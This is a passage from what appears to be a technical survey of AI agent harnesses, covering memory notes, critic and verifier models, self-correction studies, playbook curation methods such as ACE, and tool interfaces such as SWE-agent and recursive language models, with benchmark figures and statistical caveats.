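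A false note often starts as a claim that nobody checked. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a customer told an airline's agent that he was a Gold member, but the airline's records listed him as a regular one. The agent believed him and paid compensation. When a memory agent ran alongside it, the memory agent reminded it to rely on the verified records. A note saying "customer is a Gold member" would have preserved the mistake, while adding "says he" would have shown that the claim still needed checking. The memory agent itself also sometimes presented guesses too confidently.

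Some harnesses test a note before storing it. When AgenticSTS derives a new skill from a lost fight, it tests the skill in three trials. The skill must produce a good result in at least two and do no harm in any. AgenticSTS also compares the skill with those already in the library. Most candidates fail or merge with an existing skill.

Such a test can only show that a note is useful when it is written. In the text adventure, the state of the cellar door changed but the note about it remained. None of these experiments included a change like that, so we have no good estimate of how much harm outdated notes do.

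There is also some evidence that notes can hurt when agents use them outside the circumstances they were written for. On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, agents scored lower with the human-written skills than without them, by up to 7.4 points. Typically the skill prescribed a procedure that was correct in principle but too elaborate for the task, or displaced a better approach the model would have taken by default. Li and colleagues propose that every skill should state when it applies, how much work it takes to follow and what simpler method to fall back on.

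Notes from one model may also work badly for another. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models the skills and summaries from Gemini's games. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game, and each played only five games per condition, so both changes could be luck.

### Does the fault lie in the timing?

Wu and colleagues argue that many memory failures are failures of timing. By choosing when to send reminders, their memory agent raised Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

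To find out which part of the system mattered, they removed parts and reran the 278 customer-service conversations. The first column weights every conversation equally, and the second weights the three businesses equally.

| What the acting agent received | All conversations | Average of the three businesses |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Reminders when the memory agent chose to send them | 61.2% | 64.3% |
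| A reminder at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| The whole memory store at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Reminders from an agent with no memory store | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 60.8% | 62.1% |

A reminder at every step led to one more correct conversation overall than reminders at selected moments. It should have done clearly worse if choosing the right moment were decisive. The selective version leads in the second column mainly because it handled 39 of the 50 airline conversations correctly instead of 36. A score based on 278 conversations has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the differences in the table are too small to rank the variants.

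The agent with no memory store did nearly as well as the full system, so some of the gain may have come from good advice rather than memory. The memory agent was Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the Sonnet 4.5 it was helping. When Opus 4.6 filled both roles, the gains shrank to 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench, or two tasks out of 85, and 2.5 points on τ²-Bench. Opus 4.6 alone scored 66.2% on τ²-Bench, higher than Sonnet 4.5 scored with its help.

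A weak memory agent can make the agent it helps perform worse. Wu and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent for a larger Qwen model on a different set of command-line tasks. Before training, its reminders lowered the average score from 0.709 to 0.693. After it was trained on when and how to intervene, its reminders raised the score to 0.734.

There is better evidence that agents fail to look things up when they should. Zhuang and colleagues tested existing memory systems, with GPT-5.4-mini as the acting model, on MCP-Persona, a benchmark of 173 tasks in simulated personal applications such as email and chat. They then added a step that automatically searched the store whenever an action needed personal information. This raised Mem0's score from 29.5% to 35.3% and the score of a memory add-on for DeepSeek's agent harness from 36.5% to 39.1%. The stores evidently held useful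 facts that the agent had not been retrieving.

One task required the agent to post a notice in a chat channel, do something else, and then add a reaction to the notice. Mem0 had stored the reference to the notice but failed to retrieve it when the agent needed it, and by then the original result had left the context window.

However, searching more often roughly doubled the amount of text that the two systems retrieved and nearly doubled their running time. The researchers' own system, in the mode that ties notes to conditions, scored 41.2% and took 82.5 seconds per task, compared with 147.3 seconds for the DeepSeek add-on without the extra searches. A second version, which predicts what the agent will need and searches in the background, scored 44.3% and took 109.7 seconds. All the systems in this comparison had some form of memory, so the results show that some ways of delivering notes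 work better than others, but not how an agent without notes would have done.

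## Can a critic model catch the agent's mistakes?

An agent that writes a false note will keep acting on it until something corrects it. Many harnesses therefore add a critic to judge the agent's work. How much a critic can catch depends largely on the information it gets.

Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that it has exchanged her desk lamp for a brighter one, but it entered the wrong lamp in the order. The table compares four ways of checking the agent's work.

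| Who checks | What the check is based on | What happens with the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, rereading its answer | The conversation and its own reasoning | It misread the product list once and may misread it again |
| A second instance with a fresh context | The request and the answer, without the agent's reasoning | It can notice that the answer ignores part of the request, but it can't see the order |
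| A critic that can inspect or operate the environment | The order itself as well | It can open the order and compare it with the request |
| A program | The final state of the order and a rule for what is correct | It finds the error every time, provided that somebody wrote the right rule |

### Reflexion: criticism between attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early critic loop. An ordinary agent, called the actor, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, another model call uses the record and the score to write a short reflection on what went wrong. The harness saves the reflection, resets the environment and lets the actor try again. It keeps only the last one to three reflections.

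In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went looking for a lamp and failed. It then reflected that it should have found the lamp first, and its next attempt succeeded. With up to 12 rounds of trying and reflecting, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

This result depended on outside help. The game signalled when the agent had completed a task, and a simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. The game could also be reset, but a shop's agent can't take back a refund and try again.

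For programming tasks, the evaluator was a set of up to six tests that the model had written itself. With GPT-4, Reflexion raised the success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, the rate fell from 80% to 77%. The tests explain much of the difference. Of the programs that passed them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, and in those cases the agent stopped too early. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the tests were actually correct.

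Shinn and colleagues then tested the loop on 50 hard Rust programming problems, with and without some of its parts. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. The loop solved 60% with tests but no written reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests. Eight percentage points is four problems here, so these differences could be luck. The researchers suggest that without tests, the model couldn't tell when a program was already correct and made harmful edits, which is a plausible explanation for the drop to 52%.

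The loop also failed to help on WebShop, the simulated online shop, where the researchers stopped after four rounds because the reflections were not useful. Developers still use the loop, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) implements a version that stores at most three reflections.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much of such gains remains when nobody tells the model whether its answer is right. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. In one version, the researchers stopped the process as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

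| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, model decides | With the correct answer as a stopping signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The stopping signal ends the process once the model's answer is right, so the model can never replace a right answer with a wrong one, and its score can only rise or stay the same. On a multiple-choice question, the signal also lets the model work through the options until it reaches the correct one. Without the signal, GPT-3.5 changed more mathematics answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

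They found two other reasons why earlier studies had looked better. One was the number of attempts. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated mathematics problems for two rounds, producing nine responses to each, scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. The other was a poor first instruction. In a constrained writing task, the request for a review described the requirements more fully than the original request had. When the researchers moved that information into the original request, the first answer scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

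These results are for models from 2023, and others soon disputed the conclusion, for example in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024). In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in the reasoning of several open-weight models. The models often corrected the errors as they continued, even without training to reason at length. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that versions of Qwen3 trained to reason were not thrown off by wrong answers in their history.

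However, correcting a planted error may be easier than correcting one's own. A planted error can clash with the reasoning around it, while a model's own error often comes from a misunderstanding that it still has when it rereads the answer. Reviewing a finished answer is also a different task from noticing an error partway through. The 2025 result shows that models can correct some errors without outside feedback, but it does not overturn the 2023 finding about reviews.

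### A plan before the task, a check after it

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measures how well language models judge finished work in customer service. It uses the Retail and Airline parts of τ²-Bench, where a program hidden from the agent decides whether each episode ended correctly. It separately tests two additions to the harness, a plan given to the agent at the start and a verifier that accepts or rejects the result at the end.

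The agent received either a handwritten plan for its task or, as a control that SkillsBench lacked, a text with the same number of words made by shuffling words from the shop's policy. Across 265 matched pairs of episodes, with four models and 23 tasks, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 1.15 to 13.36 points. The more usual 95% interval would reach down to about zero.

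The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. Among the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, while a Kimi model did slightly worse with the plans than with the shuffled words. Without either of the two models that gained most, the 90% interval includes zero. The shuffled text did no clear harm compared with no added text.

The plans may also have contained information an agent would not normally have, since there is no record of what their writer knew. One plan told the agent what to do if the customer revised her request, which would be easy to include for someone who had seen how the simulated customer behaves. When the models wrote their own plans, Qwen Turbo gained 15.5 points over having no plan and a Doubao model gained 7.2, but the other two gained nothing. A good plan therefore seems to help, but a model may be able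 to use one without being able to write it.

The verifier was another call to the agent's own model. It saw at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not look at the shop's database. In Retail, it rejected 83 of 137 wrong episodes (61%) but also withheld 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). In a small trial in Airline, it rejected 25 of 41 wrong episodes (61%) but withheld 7 of 17 correct ones (41%).

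Of the Retail episodes that the agent presented as finished, 41% were correct, compared with 61% of those the verifier accepted. The check added less than one cent to the cost of an episode.

### What a verifier is worth

The same verifier can be useful for one agent and a nuisance for another. Let c be the share of episodes that are correct, d the share of wrong episodes that the verifier rejects, and w the share of correct episodes that it withholds. The share of accepted episodes that are correct is then

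c(1 − w) / [c(1 − w) + (1 − c)(1 − d)].

If an agent gets 70 of 100 episodes right, then at the Retail rates the verifier accepts about 58 of the 70 correct episodes and rejects the other 12. It also accepts about 12 of the 30 wrong episodes and rejects the other 18. It therefore accepts about 70 episodes in total, of which 58, or about 83%, are correct. The next table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger agent.

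| Correct episodes out of 100 | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones withheld | Share of accepted episodes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 7 | 58% |
| 70 | 18 | 12 | 83% |
| 95 | 3 | 17 | 98% |

With the strongest agent, about five of every six rejections are mistaken. Whether to use the verifier depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If 70% of episodes are correct, the verifier is worth using as long as accepting a wrong result is more than about two thirds as harmful as withholding a correct one. If 95% are correct, accepting a wrong result has to be more than five times as harmful.

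Zhang, Xu and Chen made a similar comparison for tasks that change customers' orders. When accepting a wrong result cost $2, the handwritten plan was worth more than the verifier, about $1.97 an episode against $1.53. When accepting one cost $200, the verifier was worth about $97 and the plan $35. These figures overstate the verifier's value, because they count a correct episode as a full success even if the verifier withheld it. In a real shop, somebody would have to review that episode or the customer would have to wait.

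The table also assumes that the verifier catches the same share of errors whatever the agent's ability, but the study's results suggest otherwise. Each model's success and acceptance rates let us calculate how many wrong episodes it caught when checking its own finished work.

| Model, checking itself | Share of episodes correct | Wrong finished episodes it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 2 of 16 |
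| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% | 6 of 16 |
| GLM-4 Air | 50% | 15 of 24 |
| Claude Haiku | 40% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen Turbo | 12% | 25 of 28 |
| GLM-4 Flash | 8% | 29 of 41 |

The two most successful models caught 8 of their 32 errors, or 25%. The overall rate of 61% comes mostly from models that failed often and whose failures the verifier usually caught. If we use 25% in the example with 70 correct episodes and change nothing else, only 72% of the accepted episodes are correct, which is hardly better than accepting everything. The counts are small, and we don't know how many correct episodes each model withheld. A model that rejects almost everything will catch almost every error, so Qwen Turbo's 25 out of 28 doesn't show that it judges well. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the 61% applies to a strong agent.

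A verifier that runs at the end also can't undo the agent's actions. If the agent has refunded the wrong order, rejecting the episode doesn't recover the money. *SABER* (2025) instead adds safeguards at the steps that change the environment. With a Qwen3 model trained to reason, it raised the success rate on the older τ-Bench by a relative 28% on the Airline part and 11% on the Retail part. SABER also removes unneeded text from the context window, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gain.

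Another option is to let the agent repair its work after criticism. A version of the Retail harness with an evaluator and a repair loop but no final verifier completed 36.2% of episodes correctly, compared with 37.9% for the plain agent, and cost about twice as much. With GLM-4 Air, it used more than five times as many tokens per episode. The two sets of episodes were not perfectly matched, so the small drop is only weak evidence that repair made the agent worse, but there is no sign of an improvement that would justify the extra cost.

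The hidden program that scores these episodes can also be wrong, because it applies its rule consistently even when the rule is mistaken. *SABER* reports that annotation errors and vague task descriptions in τ-Bench lowered models' scores, and it provides a corrected version of the benchmark.

### Why a critic's agreement can be weak evidence

A critic that relies on the agent's account is likely to repeat the agent's errors. In the text adventure, suppose the agent unlocked the cellar door at step 310, but its notes still list the door as locked. The agent proposes to search the village for the key. A critic that reads only the notes and the proposal will approve, because the proposal follows from the notes. To find the error, the critic would have to try the door or read the original record of step 310. A critic in one of the public Pokémon runs endorsed a false belief in much the same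 way.

We can calculate how much a critic's approval should raise our confidence in a note. By Bayes' rule,

odds after approval = odds before × P(approves | note true) / P(approves | note false).

Suppose that 70% of the agent's notes are true, so the odds that a given note is true are 7 to 3. A critic that checks the notes by trying the door might approve 90% of true notes and 20% of false ones. Its approval multiplies the odds by 4.5, raising the chance that the note is true to 91%. A critic that only reads the notes might also approve 90% of true ones, but 85% of false ones, because false notes look almost as sensible. Its approval multiplies the odds by 1.06, raising the chance to 71%. These rates are invented, but the second critic's approval would be weak evidence with any similar rates.

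If critics all read the same notes, ten approvals are little more evidence than one. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when critics see better evidence but run on the same model as the agent. A critic with a fresh context isn't influenced by the agent's earlier reasoning, but it has the same weights and may misread a product list in the same way. Majority voting is also limited, because it removes errors that vary between responses but keeps those that most responses share.

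*VeriHarness* (2026) describes a harness that compares several attempts at a task. A "resolver" investigates the claims on which the attempts disagree, and a separate "challenger" investigates those on which they all agree. If every attempt contains the same error, choosing the best one can't remove it, so the harness has to revise the answer. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model, running both investigations in one context lowered scores on all five benchmarks. This supports keeping the investigations separate, though removing the harness's library of skills lowered scores more.

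The verifier in the τ²-Bench study was exposed to both problems because it ran on the agent's own model and relied on a conversation in which the agent described its own work. This may be why the DeepSeek models missed most of their errors, but a more capable agent may also make errors that are harder to spot. An experimenter could test these explanations by giving the same episodes to the agent's own model and to a different one, first with the conversation alone and then with access to the database. If database access raised the detection rate sharply and changing the model had little effect, the missing information would be the main problem.

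### Critics that curate notes

A critic can also decide what the agent should remember for future tasks, so one bad verdict can affect many of them.

An earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, maintains a single document of advice. According to *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), a model reads the current document and the records of recent attempts, judges for itself which attempts succeeded, and writes a replacement document, all in one call. Because each update replaces the whole document, it can lose or corrupt any of the earlier advice.

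Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a failure they call context collapse. They observed it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email. After 60 updates the document contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update the model compressed the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no document. This is a single case, but any method that rewrites the whole document at each step can fail this way.

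Their own method, Agentic Context Engineering or ACE, divides the work among three roles, all played by the same model.

1. The generator attempts a task, using a "playbook" of advice from earlier tasks. It marks which entries were useful and which were misleading.
2. The reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons from its successes and errors. It can refine them over several rounds.
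3. The curator turns the lessons into a few short entries to add to the playbook.
4. An ordinary program merges these entries into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often it helped and how often it did harm. The program compares embeddings to find and remove duplicates.

No model rewrites ACE's whole playbook, so one bad update can't erase the rest. On a financial task, ACE also cut update time by 91.5% and token cost by 83.6% compared with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

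With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, ACE raised the average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4% when the reflector had the correct solutions during training, and to 57.2% when it did not. Even without a solution, the reflector can use whether the agent's code ran or failed as feedback. When the agent updated its advice during the test, ACE reached 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9%.

Much of this gain seems to come from storing lessons as separate entries. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested a version with no separate critic (the "reflector") and only one pass through the training tasks, and it scored 55.1%. Adding the critic raised the score to 56.8%, which is less than two points of the 17-point gain. Repeated passes then raised it to 59.4%.

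ACE depends on reliable feedback, as results on two financial benchmarks show. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it does financial calculations. The figures are for playbooks that the model updated during the test.

| | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| ACE, with correct answers | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, without correct answers | 67.3% | 78.5% |
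| Dynamic Cheatsheet, without correct answers | 68.3% | 62.5% |

Without the correct answers, ACE made the model worse at FiNER. Nothing in that task shows whether a label was right, so the reflector can turn a wrong label into a lesson, and the model then repeats the mistake. On Formula, ACE did well even without the answers, perhaps because a model can check a calculation more easily than a choice among 139 similar labels. The researchers report that ACE tolerates some harmful reflections and still outperforms the plain model unless every update is adversarial, but the FiNER result shows that ordinary uncertainty about the right answer can be enough to make the model worse.

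Later researchers have used ACE mainly as a baseline for their own methods. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts, but the competing method's developers made this comparison themselves, so it is not a neutral replication. That method's stored advice ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, which suggests that longer playbooks are not always better.

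*RIZZ* (2026) addresses a different weakness: a rule that helps with one family of tasks may do harm in another. It keeps separate playbooks for different kinds of task and moves a rule to the general playbook only if the rule has proved useful for several kinds. In a single playbook with two counters, a rule that helped 20 times with email and did harm five times with payments can still look like good advice for the next payment.

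The counters also depend on the model's opinion of what helped. *AgentStream* (2026), a benchmark that includes a version of ACE, instructs the agent to prefer entries with many helpful marks and few harmful ones. The reflector in this version judges an attempt from the model's reasoning alone. If that reasoning rests on a false belief, the reflector may mark the entry that caused the belief as helpful.

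*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* instead proposes choosing entries through randomized experiments on practice tasks. The harness includes an entry in some attempts, leaves it out of others at random, and compares the scores. This takes many more attempts than asking a critic, but an entry gains no advantage from merely sounding right.

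## What do tool interfaces add?

An agent's tool interface consists of the tools it can use, their descriptions and the results they return. This interface determines what the agent can see and do, so the agent, like a critic, can only catch problems it has a way to see.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a coding agent needs to find where a program checks passwords.

1. The harness puts a description of each tool in the model's input. For a search tool, it might give a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and two arguments: the text to look for and the directory to look in.
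2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as {"tool": "search", "text": "check_password", "directory": "src"}. This is ordinary text, and the model runs nothing itself.
3. The harness reads the request, checks the arguments and runs the search program.
4. The harness turns the result into text, perhaps three file names with line numbers, and adds it to the input for the next step. If the search fails, the model gets an error message instead.

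A tool can help in three ways. It can let the agent get information or take actions that the model can't on its own, such as running a project's tests. It can pass exact computation to a program, so a model that loses track of a running total can have Python add the numbers. Some builders also pass planning to a search program. Finally, a tool can present the environment in a form the model can read, as map tools do in games.

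### Commands built for a model

Tests of an early coding agent give some idea of how much the first and third kinds of help add. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems that people had reported in 12 Python projects. The model has to change the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. The researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of these tasks in three set-ups.

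| What GPT-4 Turbo could do | Tasks solved | Average cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Read files that a search program had picked, then write a fix | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Work in a Linux shell | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Use SWE-agent's own commands as well | 18.0% | $1.67 |

A shell is a text interface in which a user types commands to search, read, edit and run files. It let the model explore the project and test its fix, so the rise from 2.7% to 11.0% reflects both these abilities and the chance to work over many steps. An agent can already search and edit files in a plain shell, so the further rise to 18.0% comes mainly from how the interface presents these actions.

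Yang and colleagues also claim that SWE-agent scores 10.7 points higher than a shell agent, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt. The gap is 7 points when both agents have the example and 9 when neither does.

SWE-agent's search commands list the matches if there are 50 or fewer, and otherwise return a message requesting a narrower query. Its file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. Its edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the new text. A linter checks the code for errors and rejects edits that would break the file. The researchers changed these parts one at a time.

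| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full version | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All old results kept in full | 15.0% |

A three-point difference is only nine tasks, which is too few to rank the smaller changes in the table. The agent solved 23 fewer tasks when the edit command was removed, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. Without that command, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use a shell utility that changes text without showing the result.

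The search that showed one match at a time imitated the search function in editors made for people. With it, the agent solved 11 fewer tasks than with no search commands. That gap could be chance, but the records show that the agent often stepped through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window, which may explain the gap.

Yang and colleagues designed these commands by watching where models from 2024 went wrong, so better models might not need the same help. About half of SWE-agent's failures were fixes that didn't solve the problem or were too narrow, and a better editor would do little to prevent those.

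### A shell and about 100 lines of code

SWE-agent's developers later built a much smaller harness, mini-swe-agent, which runs its loop in about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a shell. Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) explains that in the first version, the harness extracted the command from the model's reply, without structured requests. The second version uses structured tool calls, and according to SWE-bench, scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

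The project reports 74% with Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed. In late 2024, Anthropic got the best result at the time, 49%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a shell and a text editor. A strong model can therefore get a high score without SWE-agent's commands. But we can't tell from these scores how much those commands would add today, because SWE-agent's 18% comes from a different set of tasks and a much weaker model.

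However, researchers no longer trust SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks, a sign that it had seen them in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

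Having a benchmark in the training data can affect a model's scores, and it may also make the interface look less important than it is. A model that can reproduce a fix from its training data has less need to search the project.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares the same models in two setups on a newer benchmark with 731 tasks. One is Terminus-2, a harness with only a command line, and the other is Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent.

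| Model | Command line only | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The gap for the largest model could be due to chance, but the gaps for the two smaller ones are too large for that. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored 56.7% with only a command line, above the 53.4% Anthropic reported. A command line therefore seems to be enough for some models but not others. We can't attribute the gaps entirely to Codex's tools, because the harnesses also differ in their instructions and perhaps in how well they match what OpenAI trained its models to use.

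Builders also have reasons other than scores to keep dedicated tools. A shell command reaches the harness as a string of text, while a dedicated tool has named arguments that the harness can check. Anthropic gives the example of an edit tool that won't overwrite a file if it has changed since the model last read it. A harness can likewise ask the user to confirm an action that is hard to reverse. As an alternative for shell commands, Claude Code has a second Claude model judge whether each command is safe.

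*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further and argues that all such interfaces are transitional. On this view, developers should redesign software so agents can call it directly, instead of adding a layer that adapts agents to software made for people.

### Letting the model write a program

In the basic loop, every tool result goes into the context window, even if the model needs only a small part of it or will only pass it to another tool. Alternatively, the model can write a program that calls the tools, processes their results and prints only what the model needs. CodeAct is an early design of this kind.

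Suppose an agent has to find the total value of the orders in a table with 10,000 rows and 10 columns, and each cell takes 5 tokens. The whole table takes 500,000 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token context window. A tool that returns only the column of order values would use 50,000. If the model instead writes a program to add up the column and print the total, the program and its output take only about 100 tokens. The total is also exact if the program is correct.

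The saving grows over a run because the harness resends the history at each step. In a window of 1 million tokens, the full table would add 10 million input tokens over the next 20 steps. Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual price for text it has stored from an earlier request, but those tokens would still cost as much as 1 million at the usual price.

Filtering may hide problems that the program doesn't check for. If some orders are in dollars and others in euros, the program will still print a total, and a model that never receives the rows may not detect the mistake. Printing a few rows first would reduce the risk with little extra output.

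Anthropic tested this approach on BrowseComp, the web search benchmark. When Opus 4.6 could filter the output of its own tools, its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Filtering keeps irrelevant text away from the model and leaves room for more searches, and the result doesn't separate the two effects. The same model reached 84% in Anthropic's compaction test, but the set-up was different, so comparing the scores doesn't show whether filtering or compaction helps more.

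### Recursive language models

A program can add up 10,000 amounts, but without a language model it can't easily tell which of 10,000 customer comments are complaints about late delivery. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) therefore let the program call a model. They call this system a recursive language model, or RLM.

1. The harness stores the user's whole input as a variable in a Python session, which keeps its variables from one step to the next. It also provides a function that calls a language model.
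2. The main model receives only a short description of the input, such as its length and its first few words.
3. The model writes code to examine the input. The code can cut the input into pieces, call a model on each piece in a loop and store the answers in new variables.
4. The harness runs the code and shows the main model only a shortened version of what it prints.
5. The loop ends when the code puts an answer in a variable reserved for it.

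The code could send 10,000 comments to a smaller model in batches of 50, collect the 200 lists of labels and count the complaints. An agent that starts sub-agents through ordinary tool calls would have to write out all 200 requests.

The researchers tested the design with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the code. The first two columns below cover questions about a code repository and questions that require finding a few facts in 1,000 documents. The other two cover a benchmark called OOLONG, in which the model has to classify nearly every line of a text, and a variant in which it has to compare nearly every pair of lines.

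| How GPT-5 handled the text | Code repository | 1,000 documents | Every line | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the context window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM that can't call a model from its code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM that can | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

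On the first two tests, the gain comes from keeping the text outside the context window. The 1,000 documents contain at least 6 million tokens and GPT-5's window held 272,000 tokens, so the score of zero was unavoidable. An ordinary coding agent that could search the text in a file did slightly better than the full RLM.

Calls from inside the code helped most on the other two tests, where the model had to judge the meaning of many lines. The texts in the last column had only about 32,000 tokens and fitted easily in the window, but comparing every pair is still hard because 1,000 lines make almost 500,000 pairs. These two tests had only 50 and 20 questions, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. The RLM cost $0.43 a question on the line-by-line test, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone.

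Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, found a similar pattern after training a small Qwen model on short tasks and testing it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. When a program could find the answer, the model with code alone still did well on the longer tasks. When each item needed judgement, the model did best if its code could call other models. A version with ordinary sub-agents often learned habits that worked only on short texts, such as writing out long lists by hand.

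The model also has to be able to use such an interface. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, performed poorly in the RLM harness until they trained it on 1,000 examples, which raised its scores by a median of 28%.

### JAZ: the history as a variable

In an RLM, code can work on the user's input. JAZ, the harness Li and colleagues present in *Harness as a Language*, extends this to the model's entire context, including its instructions and the full record of its actions. The model writes Python code and can call the function invoke to start a sub-agent with whichever variables the model passes to it.

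This gives the agent another way to deal with a full context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness warns the agent, which then calls `invoke` to start a sub-agent for the rest of the task. The agent passes on a summary of its progress and the complete history. The sub-agent starts with an almost empty window but can write code to search every earlier step.

The researchers tested JAZ on StuLife, the simulated semester, using GPT-5.4 nano. They looked separately at the 207 graded tasks that depend on something the agent learned more than 50 tasks earlier.

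| Harness | Tasks passed that need distant facts | Cost of a whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Code and sub-agents, without the history as a variable | 32.0% | $13.10 |
| Letta, which uses MemGPT's memory design | 61.8% | $42.10 |
| JAZ | 69.9% | $18.30 |

Across all graded tasks, JAZ's lead over Letta shrank to 1.7 points (72.6% against 70.9%). JAZ's advantage is therefore mostly in recalling distant facts, where Letta had to rely on a fixed search tool.

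Li and colleagues also let a main agent improve its sub-agents' prompts and tools while working through the AppWorld tasks. JAZ completed 74.2% of the tasks, compared with 69.9% for Agentic Context Engineering and 71.1% for code with sub-agents. Each average has a standard error of one to two points, so these differences are much less certain than the difference on distant facts.

### When tools go unused or go wrong

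In StuLife, a final exam question required the agent to recall lectures about fictional protocols, including a lecture from 497 tasks earlier. JAZ searched its history for the protocols' names and answered correctly, even though one of its runs had gone through 69 handovers by then.

The agent with code and sub-agents never searched. Its instructions were not stored in a variable, so it had to copy them at every handover. After dozens of copies, it had lost both the procedure for keeping its history and the warning that the protocols were fictional. It answered the question from general knowledge and got it wrong.

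In the run that Li and colleagues describe, Letta searched with a tool that couldn't look for an exact phrase. The tool returned the exam question and messages about protocols with similar names. Letta answered the question correctly in only one of its three runs. An agent with access to the raw text could have written an exact search in one line.

Small faults in an interface can matter as much as its design. Li and colleagues compared two implementations of the same design, code with sub-agents. Using the same model, the pass rate on StuLife was 30.2% with an existing implementation and 60.0% with their own. They attribute the gap to defects in the older implementation's prompts and code environment. They had an incentive to tune their own implementation carefully, but the comparison still shows how much a result can depend on details that a description of the design leaves out.

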